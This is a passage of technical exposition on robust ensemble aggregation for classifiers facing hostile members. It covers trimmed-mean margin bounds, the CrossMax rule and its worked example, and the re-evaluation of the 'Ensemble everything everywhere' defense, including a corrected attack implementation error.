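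The result is always fairly close to the average of the honest scores, much as the interval methods stay close to the true temperature when a few sensors are faulty. But even a small error can change which class has the highest score. If the honest scores for three classes average 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, an estimate of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 is off by only 0.01 but puts the second class first.

Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as the average without any hostile outputs if the margin between that average's top two classes is at least

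2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the classifiers' scores, before any corruption, for the class on which they differ most. The constant κ is 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 17 classifiers, 4 of them hostile, the required margin is about 5.6σ. With three classifiers, one of them hostile, it is about 9.9σ, so even a modest σ of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.99. The condition is stricter than necessary in many cases, but it shows how weak the guarantee is for a small group whose honest classifiers differ.

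They also tested a trained combiner with 17 classifiers, 4 of them hostile, and recorded its lowest accuracy over five kinds of attack. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the combiner alone scored 47.4 percent. Adding a trimmed mean when the system runs raised this to 67.0 percent, training the combiner on attacked scores instead raised it to 65.1, and doing both raised it to 68.0. The improvement was much smaller on CIFAR-10, from 46.0 to 51.4 percent, and on news articles, from 76.4 to 77.5.

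Training a combiner to resist attacks is easier than training an image classifier to do so, because the attacker can change only a few lists of probabilities instead of thousands of pixels. The combiner also ignores the order of its inputs, so it has to deal with only the 2,380 ways to choose 4 hostile classifiers from 17, rather than 24 times as many cases. In practice, training on a small sample of these choices was enough.

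### CrossMax and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a rule for raw scores called *CrossMax*. It has three steps:

1. From each classifier's scores, subtract that classifier's highest score, so that its first choice gets 0 and every other class a negative number.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any classifier now gives it.
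3. Take the median for each class and output the class with the highest one. If the channels differ in quality, use a fixed rank instead, such as the third-highest score.

For example, two honest classifiers give A, B and C raw scores of 5, 3, 0 and 4, 3, 1, while a hostile one gives 0, 100, 0. The sum rule picks B with a total of 106. After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are 0, −2, −5 for the first classifier, 0, −1, −3 for the second and −100, 0, −100 for the hostile one. The second step changes only the scores for C, to −2, 0 and −97. The medians are then 0 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so A wins.

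A plain median of the raw scores also picks A here. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted CrossMax both to block a hostile channel and to resist altered pictures, which can affect all the channels. In a test with ten networks and an ε of 4/255, a median without the two subtractions was right on 4 percent of the attacked pictures, and CrossMax was right on 22 percent. Reversing the order of the subtractions reduced CrossMax's accuracy to zero.

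Their full system used the layers of a single network as channels and showed the network several blurred and noisy versions of each picture. Without training the network on attacked pictures, they reported about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks with an ε of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was better than the best published one.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that most of this robustness came from the weakness of the attacks. PGD follows the slope of the network's error, and the random noise and CrossMax made that slope so jagged that the standard attacks missed existing misleading pictures. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, altered pictures to fool that simpler system, and then showed them to the original one. With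 this method, several changes to the noise and more steps, they reduced accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. They tested a publicly available version of the system on only 100 pictures from each collection, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

Their first attempt contained a serious mistake. The attack ran in rounds and measured ε in each round from the previous round's picture instead of the original. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the changes could reach 20 times the limit after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above are from their corrected version.

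Fort's own attack, with the correct limit, left a stronger version of the system with more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary and accepts that the system is somewhat vulnerable to such attacks. He also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered house and an altered sea with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the system had. Some of the system's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the altered pictures, but two pictures are too few to tell how many.
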